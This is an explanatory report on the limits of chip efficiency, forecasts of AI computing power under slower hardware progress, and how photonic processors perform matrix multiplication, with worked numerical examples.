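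Chipmakers can in principle keep adding silicon, since TSMC plans ever larger packages. But more silicon uses more power and needs more memory, and HWCooling reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems. A larger package raises performance per dollar only if its price rises more slowly than the amount of silicon, and Nvidia's margin limits how far that can go. The TPU v6e, priced near cost, offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, which gives a rough idea of how much cheaper chips could become if margins shrank. The gain from smaller margins would also happen only once.

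Dally is more optimistic. In 2024 he expected another factor of 10 in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He cites a small research chip, made on a 5-nanometre process, that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt, about ten times the B200's figure. It reaches this at 0.46 volts. The chip can run at up to 1.05 volts, and its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, so it gives up speed for efficiency. A data centre that ran its chips this slowly would need several times as many of them, which is affordable only if silicon is cheap. The test chip also covers only 0.15 square millimetres and avoids most of the energy that a full GPU spends on moving data.

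### How far ordinary transistors can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency that conventional digital chips could reach. They added up the two largest uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them.

The estimate of transistor energy starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the heat released when a computer erases a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor needs more than this to switch reliably, so the estimate uses a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so the estimate uses a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

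The energy needed to charge the wires is

energy = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage².

With values from the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the wires and the transistors each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Sampling the full ranges gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, assuming a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, and one standard deviation either way covers roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Compared directly at 4 bits, Rubin is 240 to 310 times less efficient than the estimated limit. A 200-fold gain would take about 16 years if efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, and about 20 years at 30 per cent.

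How close chips can get to this limit depends largely on voltage, because the energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. Lowering the supply from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut that energy by a factor of 12. Some circuit studies put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts, but other researchers argue that a practical chip needs at least 0.5, which would save only a factor of 2. The industry's 2022 roadmap expected about 0.6 volts in 2037, with gates 38 nanometres apart instead of 48. If wires shorten in the same proportion, the energy used in them would fall by a factor of only 1.7.

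Most of the remaining room for improvement is therefore in cutting overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 5,000. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times what the multiplier needs. Specialised designs can remove some of this overhead, but they run fewer kinds of program.

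The estimate leaves out the energy of fetching data from DRAM, which Ho and colleagues put at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 80 picojoules for a 16-bit number. The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at peak speed, so a chip that cannot reuse each number it fetches many times will stay far from the limit. The limit also applies only to conventional digital chips, because Ho and colleagues excluded analog circuits, computing inside memory, optical links and reversible logic, which would recover the energy in each switch instead of releasing it as heat.

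## What slower chip progress would do to forecasts of AI computing power

Forecasts of AI computing power usually extend its recent growth, which comes partly from higher spending on chips and partly from better performance per dollar. If performance per dollar stopped improving and spending kept growing at its recent pace, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 13-fold in five years instead of about 98-fold. Spending may not keep that pace, in which case growth would depend mostly on chip progress.

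### Spending and performance per dollar

The computing power sold in a quarter is what buyers spend multiplied by what each dollar buys, so the yearly growth factors multiply too:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 56 per cent of the growth in computing power and better performance per dollar for 44 per cent.

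This division is only approximate, because the two series cover different periods and measure speed differently. The 2.5 figure runs from 2024 into 2026, and Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit speed with an H100's. The 1.49 figure covers 2023 to 2025 and reflects the GB300's fast 4-bit circuits.

According to Epoch AI's table of quarterly spending, buyers spent $22.4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. That is a rise of 1.76-fold a year. Over the same seven quarters, performance per dollar rose 1.50-fold a year if the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit value. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.6-fold a year in the computing power bought, so using the same period for both makes little difference.

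The AI computing power sold rose roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, for which the company had recorded no sales by July 2026. Google's TPUs showed no such lull. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

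The largest users of AI computing are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, which implies that computing per dollar grows 1.43-fold. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending grows 3-fold a year. Companies can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. A company that used a tenth of the world's AI computing and increased its spending 4-fold a year, while the total grew 1.7-fold, would need all of it in less than three years.

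### Five years ahead

The table holds spending growth at 1.68-fold a year and varies only the growth in performance per dollar. The last column shows what would happen if spending stopped growing.

| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Computing sold per quarter after five years | Years to reach 98 times | After five years with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 98 times | 5 | 7.3 times |
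| 1.2 | 33 times | 6.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1.0 | 13 times | 8.9 | no growth |

The growth rate in the middle row is illustrative. It is lower than the 32 to 41 per cent a year in the longer records and higher than the recent growth in transistor density. Lower chip prices alone could sustain it for a while. If Nvidia's prices fell enough over five years for the GB300 to match the TPU v6e, which offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar, the GB300's performance per dollar would rise 20 per cent a year without any improvement in the chip.

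The 13-fold figure is uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for growth in performance per dollar is 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold a year, so past spending could have grown 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year. If spending kept growing at those rates for five years and chips did not improve, computing power would increase between 8-fold and 21-fold.

Spending is the more doubtful assumption. Growth of 1.68-fold a year would raise chip purchases from $60 billion a quarter at the end of 2025 to about $800 billion a quarter at the end of 2030, or $3.2 trillion a year. Epoch AI describes all capital spending on AI, including buildings and power, as approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth of 1.68-fold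 a year would require borrowing, outside investors or much higher revenue.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year while the number of tokens people want grows roughly 10-fold, although the demand figures are rough. Demand growing this fast could support higher revenue. If chip progress stalled, buyers facing such a shortage might spend more, which would offset part of the lost computing power, or they might spend less because each dollar invested would earn less than planned.

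### How two earlier forecasts have fared

In December 2021, a writer using the name Veedrac argued that Moore's law was healthier than people in the industry believed. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for five decades, and Veedrac expected that trend to continue by default. People had been announcing the law's end for more than 20 years, so another announcement was weak evidence. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs in 2021.

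Density has since fallen well below the trend of doubling every 2.5 years, which would have made N2 about 4.6 times as dense as N5. TSMC advertises 1.9 times for logic and 1.5 times for a mixed chip. A14, due in 2028, should reach about 410 million logic transistors per square millimetre if TSMC's stated gains hold, less than half of what the roadmap implied.

Veedrac correctly saw in 2021 that DRAM had become a bottleneck, but expected other technologies to replace it. One candidate stores bits in a layer of carbon nanotubes that an electric field pushes together or apart. Others included new kinds of transistor memory and resistive memory. With so many options and so much demand, Veedrac thought it "all but inevitable that some technology will replace DRAM".

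Four years later, Veedrac reviewed the essay. The 3-nanometre generation had made the densest chips only about 35 per cent denser, and Veedrac saw "a stark lack of progress", though no 2-nanometre products had yet come out. Veedrac also concluded that the essay had understated how serious the SRAM problem was. Meanwhile, the roadmap's target date for an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the spacing between adjacent lines) had slipped from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac left open whether the delay showed that shrinking had reached a limit or that chipmakers had found easier gains elsewhere.

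Little more had been heard of most of the new memories, and 3D XPoint, one of the few to reach the market, had been discontinued. DRAM had improved more than Veedrac expected, and its most likely successor was now 3D DRAM, not a new kind of memory. Veedrac admitted to overrating the benefit of having ten candidates for one job. If ten independent candidates each had a 10 per cent chance, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But these candidates all had to beat the same cheap, mature product, so their failures were not independent. This error matters for photonic processors, which also have to displace an established technology that keeps improving.

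The essay was more accurate about the growth of AI computing as a whole. Veedrac expected that companies could spend far more on hardware, and they did.

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, replied to the 2021 essay by giving a 65 per cent chance that standard AI processors would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance of a hundredfold gain. He expected better manufacturing to contribute about a factor of 2 and better low-precision matrix circuits a factor of 5. Veedrac was more pessimistic.

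Veedrac's review put the gain so far at about 2.9 times for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, an estimate that came from the AI model Claude, and expected roughly 8 times by 2028 if the trend continued. The review predates Rubin. With Rubin included, the result depends heavily on the precision:

| Compared with Nvidia's A100 at 400 watts | Gain in peak operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Rubin at 16 bits, A100 at 16 bits | 2.3–2.9 times |
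| Rubin at 8 bits, A100 at 8 bits | 5–6 times |
| Rubin at 4 bits, A100 at 8 bits | 10–12 times |

These figures use the uncertain estimates of Rubin's power from the previous section. At 8 bits, Cannell's forecast requires roughly another doubling by 2028. At 16 bits, it is far from coming true, but if precision is allowed to fall, the target has already been about met. Cannell did not specify a precision, although his emphasis on low-precision circuits suggests that he did not mean 16 bits.

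The starting point is also unclear, because Nvidia sold the A100 in a 250-watt version with the same peak speed, and Cannell cited that wattage in the discussion. Rubin's gain at 8 bits is only three- to fourfold compared with that version. All of these are peak figures, so even an agreed score would be a poor measure of the energy that a real program uses.

### When spending can no longer grow

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov makes the best-known argument that growth will slow sharply once budgets stop rising. He starts from the largest system used to train a single model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. Nesov expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a computing speed about 160 times that of GPT-4's system. At that rate, computing speed grows 3.55-fold a year. He estimated that the cost of such systems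 was rising 2.35-fold a year.

At that rate, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure impossible unless AI first becomes a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, the computing power of training systems can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which he estimates increases 1.4-fold a year. He calculates that this computing power will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase will take another 22 years, until about 2050.

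On a fixed budget, the time needed to increase computing power 2,000-fold depends heavily on chip progress. It is ln 2,000 ÷ ln r years, where r is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year. That is 19 years if r is 1.49 and 42 years if r is 1.2. If performance per dollar stopped improving, a fixed budget would never produce the increase.

Nesov's numbers for 2026 have held up. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than the 1 to 1.25 million that Nesov's Abilene figures imply. His 2028 system, equal to about 15 million H100s, looks less likely, since Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach only 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies might link several sites for one training run, but they would still have to build them, and Epoch estimates that building a gigawatt-scale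 data centre takes about two years.

Training runs do not use all of their owners' computing capacity, partly because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate for training any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. Nesov calculated that a 2026 system could support about 4 × 10²⁷, more than four times as many. A larger run may exist, because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

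Commenters on Nesov's essay questioned how long the slowdown would last. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 per cent reduction would happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by about 2.8. Another commenter estimated from the supply of chips that production could grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per unit of silicon 1.2-fold. The combined growth of 1.56-fold a year would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

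Nesov later accepted 2045 as plausible for a different reason. The largest investment projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year. If the largest AI budgets also grow three- to fourfold over a generation, computing power will grow somewhat faster than chips improve. Nesov expects a painful contraction in the early 2030s before that growth resumes, but only if AI disappoints commercially, which he does not consider the most likely outcome.

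A more basic objection is that chip progress might stop. Nvidia and its suppliers fund research from chip sales, so if sales stopped growing, research budgets would too, and better chips might become harder to develop. Nesov responds that performance per dollar has kept improving even though transistor counts per die have mostly stalled. He thinks it is hard to predict what will sustain the trend at any given time, but that the trend has been a better guide than any list of causes.

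The historical data support him. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. That is again growth of 49 per cent a year over nine years. TSMC's advertised logic density rose only 5.4-fold between the 16-nanometre process used for the P100 and N5.

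The record is weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because much of the performance growth beyond gains in transistor density came from one-time improvements such as shorter number formats. Other improvements may replace them, as has happened before. But Nesov's forecast depends on 1.4-fold growth continuing for two decades after these gains run out, so it could be too optimistic about hardware in 2050 even though it predicts a slowdown.

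### What better algorithms add

Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same hardware, and it adds a third factor to the formula:

growth in effective computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI found that the price of a token from a model of a given ability fell more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025. The performance per dollar of newly sold chips rose about 1.85-fold over roughly the same period, so other causes account for a factor of more than 5. Much of that probably came from smaller models that match older, larger ones and from better software for running models. Lower profit margins may also have contributed. Price falls differed widely between tasks.

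Some of the software gains are easy to calculate. *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, for users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. For a batch of about 870 users, prefill followed by decoding takes about 2.2 seconds in theory. Starting the next batch's prefill during decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise wait for memory. This cuts the time per batch to 1.3 seconds, so the same rack produces 1.7 times as many tokens.

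Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The hardware's peak speed limits what such methods can gain. In the 111 real tests that Epoch compared with its calculations, systems reached about 65 per cent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak memory bandwidth, so there is still some room for improvement.

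New training methods can also make models more capable. One is reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. Recent progress suggests that it does more than bring out abilities the model already had, as Nesov worried in 2025 that it might. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Greater computing power also contributed to the faster pace, so the difference is not purely algorithmic.

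Fast algorithmic progress shortens the delay that stalled chips would cause. Suppose algorithms multiply effective computing power by 2.4 a year, which is about what the price figures imply after accounting for hardware gains. Effective computing power then grows 6-fold a year on present trends and 4-fold if chips' performance per dollar stops improving. After five years the stalled case is behind by a factor of 7.3, the same as without algorithmic progress. But it needs only about 1.4 more years to reach the five-year level of present trends, compared with 3.9 without algorithmic progress.

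This calculation wrongly treats the three factors as independent. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage would eventually slow their work. One reply to Nesov guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its present rate. If that guess is right, slower growth in computing power around 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

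## How light multiplies a matrix

A photonic processor multiplies a matrix by sending light through a device whose optical properties represent the weights. Each input sets the brightness or phase of a beam, each weight sets how much of the beam gets through, and a photodetector, which turns light into electric current, adds up the beams that reach it. A digital chip charges wires and switches transistors for every MAC, whereas a photonic device multiplies and adds as light passes through it. The five main designs differ in how large a matrix they can hold and how fast its weights can change.

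### A 2 by 2 product in light

Light normally passes through materials without affecting other light, so each output of an optical device is a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also what multiplying by a matrix produces. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) gives the example of white paint, which multiplies the light scattering through it by a random matrix with more than a million rows and columns. It is harder to build a device that multiplies by the specific matrix a neural network needs.

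The tiny layer from the background section has the weights 2 and 1 in its first row and −1 and 3 in its second, and it turns the inputs 4 and 5 into 13 and 11. A simple optical device can dim light but not brighten it, so every number must first shrink to a fraction. Dividing the inputs by 5 gives 0.8 and 1. Dividing the weights by 3 gives 0.667 and 0.333 for the first row, and −0.333 and 1 for the second. A circuit of the kind that Tang, Okano and colleagues (2024) built in *Waveguide-multiplexed photonic matrix-vector multiplication processor using multiport photodetectors* would compute the first output like this:

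1. Two modulators, components that let through a chosen fraction of the light, set one beam to 0.8 of full brightness and another to 1.
2. Splitters copy both beams, so that each row of the matrix gets its own pair. Copying makes the beams dimmer, but by a known factor that the electronics can correct.
3. Two more modulators let through 0.667 of the first beam and 0.333 of the second, which leaves 0.533 and 0.333.
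4. Both beams fall on one photodetector, whose current is proportional to their total, 0.867.
5. Multiplying by 5 × 3 = 15 undoes the scaling and gives 13.

The second row contains a negative weight, and brightness cannot fall below zero. One solution is to send the positive and negative contributions to separate detectors and subtract one current from the other. The positive detector receives 1 × 1 = 1 and the negative one receives 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.267. Multiplying the difference, 0.733, by 15 gives 11.

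Another solution is to shift all the weights so that none is negative. If the range from −3 to 3 becomes 0 to 1, the second row's weights become 0.333 and 1, and its detector reads 0.8 × 0.333 + 1 × 1 = 1.267. A reference row, whose weights are all 0.5 to represent zero, gives 0.9. Multiplying the difference of 0.367 by 5 × 6 = 30 gives 11 again.

Some designs use the phase of the light instead, meaning the position of its crests and troughs. Delaying a wave by half a cycle turns its crests into troughs, which changes the sign of its amplitude. Waves in step add, and waves half a cycle apart cancel. This interference gives negative numbers directly, but the laser light has to stay in step throughout the device. A photodetector measures brightness, which is the square of the amplitude, so 13 and −13 give the same reading unless the device compares the output with a reference beam.

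All of these schemes represent numbers as physical quantities, so their answers are approximate. McMahon notes that analog computers of any kind rarely achieve more than about 10 bits of precision, which is usually enough for inference.

### Optical transistors, quantum photonics and optical links

Photonic processors multiply matrices in analog for programs that can tolerate small errors, so they work without optical transistors. Those transistors would switch one beam of light with another and could in principle replace a computer's digital logic. McMahon writes that general-purpose computers must be free of errors, that only digital logic is known to achieve this, and that optical transistors cannot compete with electronic ones.

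Quantum photonics uses some of the same hardware. *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers* (Clements, Humphreys and colleagues, 2016) describes a circuit for both quantum and classical photonics. Quantum devices depend on quantum states such as single photons, while a photonic processor uses ordinary laser light. Data centres already depend on optical interconnect, which moves data between chips or racks as light but does no computing.

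McMahon also argues that light is useful for computing because of its bandwidth, which is about 100,000 times that of electronic circuits, its low losses in transit, and the ability of many beams to share the same space. He rejects the popular idea that optical computers would be better because light travels fast.

### Lenses and modulators in free space

The oldest of the five designs sends light through open space. In 1978 Joseph Goodman and two colleagues described the Stanford multiplier, in which the brightness of each light source in a row represents one input. Lenses spread the light from each source over one column of a transparency, whose darkness at each point represents a weight. More lenses then focus each row of the transparency onto its own detector. The device could handle only positive numbers. A year later, Tamura and Wyant used interference to handle negative ones, but their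 weights were recorded on photographic film and could take only two values.

Researchers tried optical neural networks in the 1980s, but the effort faded. McMahon gives three reasons: interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s, electronic chips were improving faster than any alternative, and optical components were much worse than they are now. Photonic processors still have to compete with improving electronic chips, though this is less of a problem than it was.

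In *Fully reconfigurable coherent optical vector-matrix multiplication* (2020), Spall, Guo and colleagues built a modern version with weights that a computer can change. A laser lights up a panel of tiny mirrors, and the share of mirrors switched on in each block represents an input. The light then reflects off a liquid-crystal panel that sets both its brightness and its phase, so weights can be negative. A cylindrical lens, which bends light in only one direction, brings the light from each row together so that the waves add. The team found the sign of each output by comparing its phase with that of a reference row.

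The number of pixels determines the array size. The liquid-crystal panel had about 340 usable pixels on each side, and each weight took up five pixels plus a one-pixel gap, so N could reach 56. Current panels would allow an array of about 300 by 150. Output errors were typically around 2 per cent of the largest possible value. Liquid crystals take milliseconds to change, so a device like this has to reuse each matrix for many inputs.

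A device can replace lenses with a slab of material that bends light differently at each point. *Making light work of matrix multiplication* (Oaks-Leaf, 2026) describes a millimetre-scale version from Cornell University that has a programmable pattern and has handled vectors of 49 numbers.

### Meshes of interferometers

Bulky lenses are hard to keep aligned to a fraction of a wavelength, so later designs moved the optics onto a chip. The light travels in waveguides, narrow strips of silicon or a similar material that confine it much as a wire confines current. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer consists of two waveguides that come close enough to mix their light, separate, and then come close again to mix it a second time. Between the two mixing points, a heater or other phase shifter delays the light in one waveguide, which controls how much light leaves through each output.

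With a suitable setting, the interferometer turns the amplitudes a and b into a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ. If a and b are the coordinates of an arrow, this rotates the arrow by the angle θ. The arrow's length stays the same because the interferometer only redistributes the light. Most weight matrices also stretch the arrow, so a mesh needs another step to apply them.

Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a separate scaling of each coordinate, and another rotation, a result known as the singular value decomposition. For the example layer, both rotations happen to be 10.9 degrees clockwise, and the scalings are 2.193 and 3.193:

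- The first rotation turns (4, 5) into (4.87, 4.15).
- The scaling turns this into (10.69, 13.26).
- The second rotation gives (13, 11).

A chip without optical amplifiers cannot brighten light, so it cannot scale by 2.193 and 3.193 directly. It scales by 2.193 ÷ 3.193 = 0.687 and 3.193 ÷ 3.193 = 1 instead, and the electronics multiply the results by 3.193 at the end.

Larger matrices need a mesh in which neighbouring waveguides meet repeatedly. Michael Reck and colleagues showed in 1994 that a triangular mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can perform any rotation of N amplitudes. Clements and colleagues rearranged it into a rectangle, which shortened the longest path from 2N − 3 interferometers to N. They calculate the settings by zeroing the matrix's off-diagonal entries one at a time, and each step fixes one interferometer. Two such meshes and N scalings use N² interferometers in total,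 one for each weight.

Shen, Harris and colleagues at MIT used this method in a chip with 56 interferometers, described in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (2016). The work revived interest in the field after its journal publication in 2017. The chip ran a two-layer network, with a 4 by 4 matrix in each layer, to identify which of four vowels a person had spoken. The team used a conventional computer to train the network and to do the nonlinear steps between layers. In a test on 180 recordings, the chip got 138 right (76.7 per cent), compared with 165 (91.7 per cent) in a simulation. The main sources of error were detector noise and imprecise phases, and heat leaking between neighbouring phase shifters made the phases less precise.

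Loss limits the size of a mesh because light passes through more interferometers as N grows. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, assume that a heated interferometer passes about 95 per cent of its light. A beam that crosses 65 of them, as in an array with N = 64, keeps 3 per cent of its light, and with N = 128 it keeps 0.1 per cent. Small manufacturing errors also add up along the path, so meshes need careful calibration.

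Changing the weights requires changing the phases, usually with heaters. Heaters are slow, and the well-insulated ones in Tang and colleagues' circuit respond only a few thousand times a second. *Scalable and self-correcting photonic computation using balanced photonic binary tree cascades* (2022) lists mechanical movement, phase-change materials and electric fields as alternatives.

### Microrings, with one wavelength per input

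A microring is a loop of waveguide beside a straight one. Light enters the loop only if a whole number of its wavelengths fits around the loop, so each ring acts on one narrow band of wavelengths and lets the rest pass. *Neuromorphic Silicon Photonic Networks* (Tait, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a network based on a scheme called broadcast and weight. Each input modulates light of its own wavelength, a single waveguide carries all the wavelengths, and every row of the matrix receives a copy. Each row has one ring per input, and a photodetector at the end adds the power of all the wavelengths.

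Each ring divides its light between two outputs, and the difference between the signals from two detectors gives the result. An equal split represents a weight of zero, as *Photonic neural networks based on integrated silicon microresonators* (2023) explains. For the example's weight of −0.333, the ring sends a third of the light to the positive detector and two thirds to the negative one. Heating the ring or applying a voltage shifts its resonance, which changes the split.

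The number of inputs depends on how many wavelengths the rings can tell apart. A ring responds to frequencies spaced at regular intervals, typically about 1 terahertz, so all the inputs must fit within one interval. According to Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, each input needs a bandwidth about ten times the rate at which its value changes, or the ring distorts the signal. One terahertz therefore holds 100 inputs at a billion values per second but only 10 at 10 billion, so running the rings faster does not increase the number of multiplications each row performs per second.

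Real rings may hold even fewer inputs. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) describes a design in which the interval has room for four wavelengths, so a row of 16 weights takes four separate blocks whose currents add together. Tait and colleagues built 16 ring weights and only simulated the 576 needed for a 24-neuron network. Rings also drift as the temperature changes, so controllers have to keep correcting them.

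### Crossbars with stored or fixed weights

In a photonic crossbar, inputs travel along horizontal waveguides, outputs collect in vertical ones, and a light-absorbing cell at each crossing represents a weight. In *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020), Feldmann, Youngblood and colleagues made the cells from a phase-change material, which can be crystalline or glassy. The crystalline form absorbs most of the light, the glassy form lets most of it through, and mixtures give values in between. Strong light pulses change the mixture, which then stays the same without power. This suits inference, where the weights are fixed. Negative weights come from a reference column, as in the worked example.

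The device loses light when it splits each input among the N columns, and again when it merges N beams into one waveguide. Even with perfectly clear cells, only 1/N² of an input's light reaches any one detector, or 1/4,096 for N = 64. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues conclude that these losses limit crossbars to about 100 by 100. Tang and colleagues avoid the merging loss by leading every waveguide into one wide photodetector. They built one with 16 inputs and estimate that the design could handle about 250. Lower-loss materials may also help. *Low-loss phase-change material based programmable mode converter for photonic computing* (2026) estimates that its cells could in principle support arrays larger than 128 by 128.

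Permanently fixed weights take up much less space. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing*, etched patterns into silicon that each multiply by a 2 by 2 matrix in an area of 9.6 by 4.8 micrometres. About 30 per cent of the light gets through. The patterns cannot be reprogrammed after manufacture, so the team combined them with adjustable interferometers, since a chip made entirely of fixed patterns would become obsolete with the model it was built for.

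### Homodyne detection, with weights sent as light

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2019) proposed and simulated a machine that sends both inputs and weights as pulses of light, so the optics need not store the weights. A pulse of amplitude a meets a pulse of amplitude b at a half-silvered mirror, which sends their sum to one detector and their difference to another. The detectors measure (a + b)²/2 and (a − b)²/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2ab, so the detectors do the multiplying, a method called homodyne detection.

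For the first row of the example, the pair 4 and 2 gives 18 − 2 = 16, and the pair 5 and 1 gives 18 − 8 = 10. The charge builds up over the two pulses to 26, which is twice 13. For the second row, 4 and −1 give 4.5 − 12.5 = −8, and 5 and 3 give 32 − 2 = 30. The total is 22, or twice 11, and the negative weight needs no special treatment.

Each row needs only one pair of detectors, however many inputs it has, because the inputs arrive one after another. Hamerly and colleagues therefore expected the design to reach a million neurons or more, far beyond what meshes allow. The weights can also change with every pulse, so the design suits the products of queries and keys in a language model, where both matrices change with each input.

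In return, the machine must generate a pulse for every weight each time it uses the matrix. Hamerly and colleagues suggest splitting the weight beams among many users' inputs, so that the users share the work of generating the pulses. The weight and input pulses must also come from the same laser and travel nearly equal distances to stay in step. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) applies a similar idea on a chip, feeding in a large matrix piece by piece over time.

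### Several products at once

Light of different wavelengths can pass through the same device without mixing, so one matrix can multiply several vectors at once. In the example, two wavelengths could carry the inputs 4 and 5, and two others could carry 1 and 2. All four would cross the same four weights. Filters at the end would then send each pair to its own detectors, which would read 13 and 11 for the first vector and 4 and 5 for the second. The device would do eight MACs in one pass instead of four.

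Feldmann and colleagues designed their chip to use 16 wavelengths in this way, so that it could multiply four vectors by a 4 by 4 matrix at once. The wavelengths came from a frequency comb, a tiny ring that turns light from one laser into many evenly spaced wavelengths. Their comb produced about 250 wavelengths, spaced 100 gigahertz apart over more than 25 terahertz. Ring-based multipliers need different wavelengths for the inputs of a single vector, so they have fewer left for processing several vectors at once.

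A waveguide can also carry light in several shapes, or modes. *Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips typically carry four to eight modes before signals leak between them, compared with tens to more than a hundred wavelengths. Using both polarisations at most doubles the number of channels. *Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (2026) combines wavelengths, modes and radio-frequency channels in one chip. Processing vectors in parallel this way saves space because they share the same weights, but each vector still needs its own modulators, detectors and converters.

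### Why results return to electronics

Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Light is poorly suited to this step because the light leaving most materials is proportional to the light entering them, the same property that makes it good at multiplying matrices. Saumil Bandyopadhyay, who led the work on a later MIT chip, says in MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* that "photons don't interact with each other very easily", so forcing them to interact takes a lot of power.

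Shen and colleagues hoped to use saturable absorbers, materials that block weak light and let strong light through. They estimated that each neuron would need about 1 milliwatt of light, so a layer with 4,096 outputs would need about 4 watts. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the usual limit for a laser on a chip at around 0.1 watts. Crystals that double the frequency of light can compute x², but they also work best with intense beams. *Spatially Parallel All-optical Neural Networks* (2025) states that most existing methods cannot be programmed to perform the different functions that networks use.

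*High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor* (2026) describes an all-optical network that alternates layers that multiply with layers that apply a nonlinear function to the light, though it still calls the lack of a practical optical method for the nonlinear step "a formidable bottleneck". The chip in *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) keeps the signal as light from layer to layer but uses small electronic circuits for the nonlinearity. It diverts a little of the light to photodiodes, whose current then changes the light that remains.

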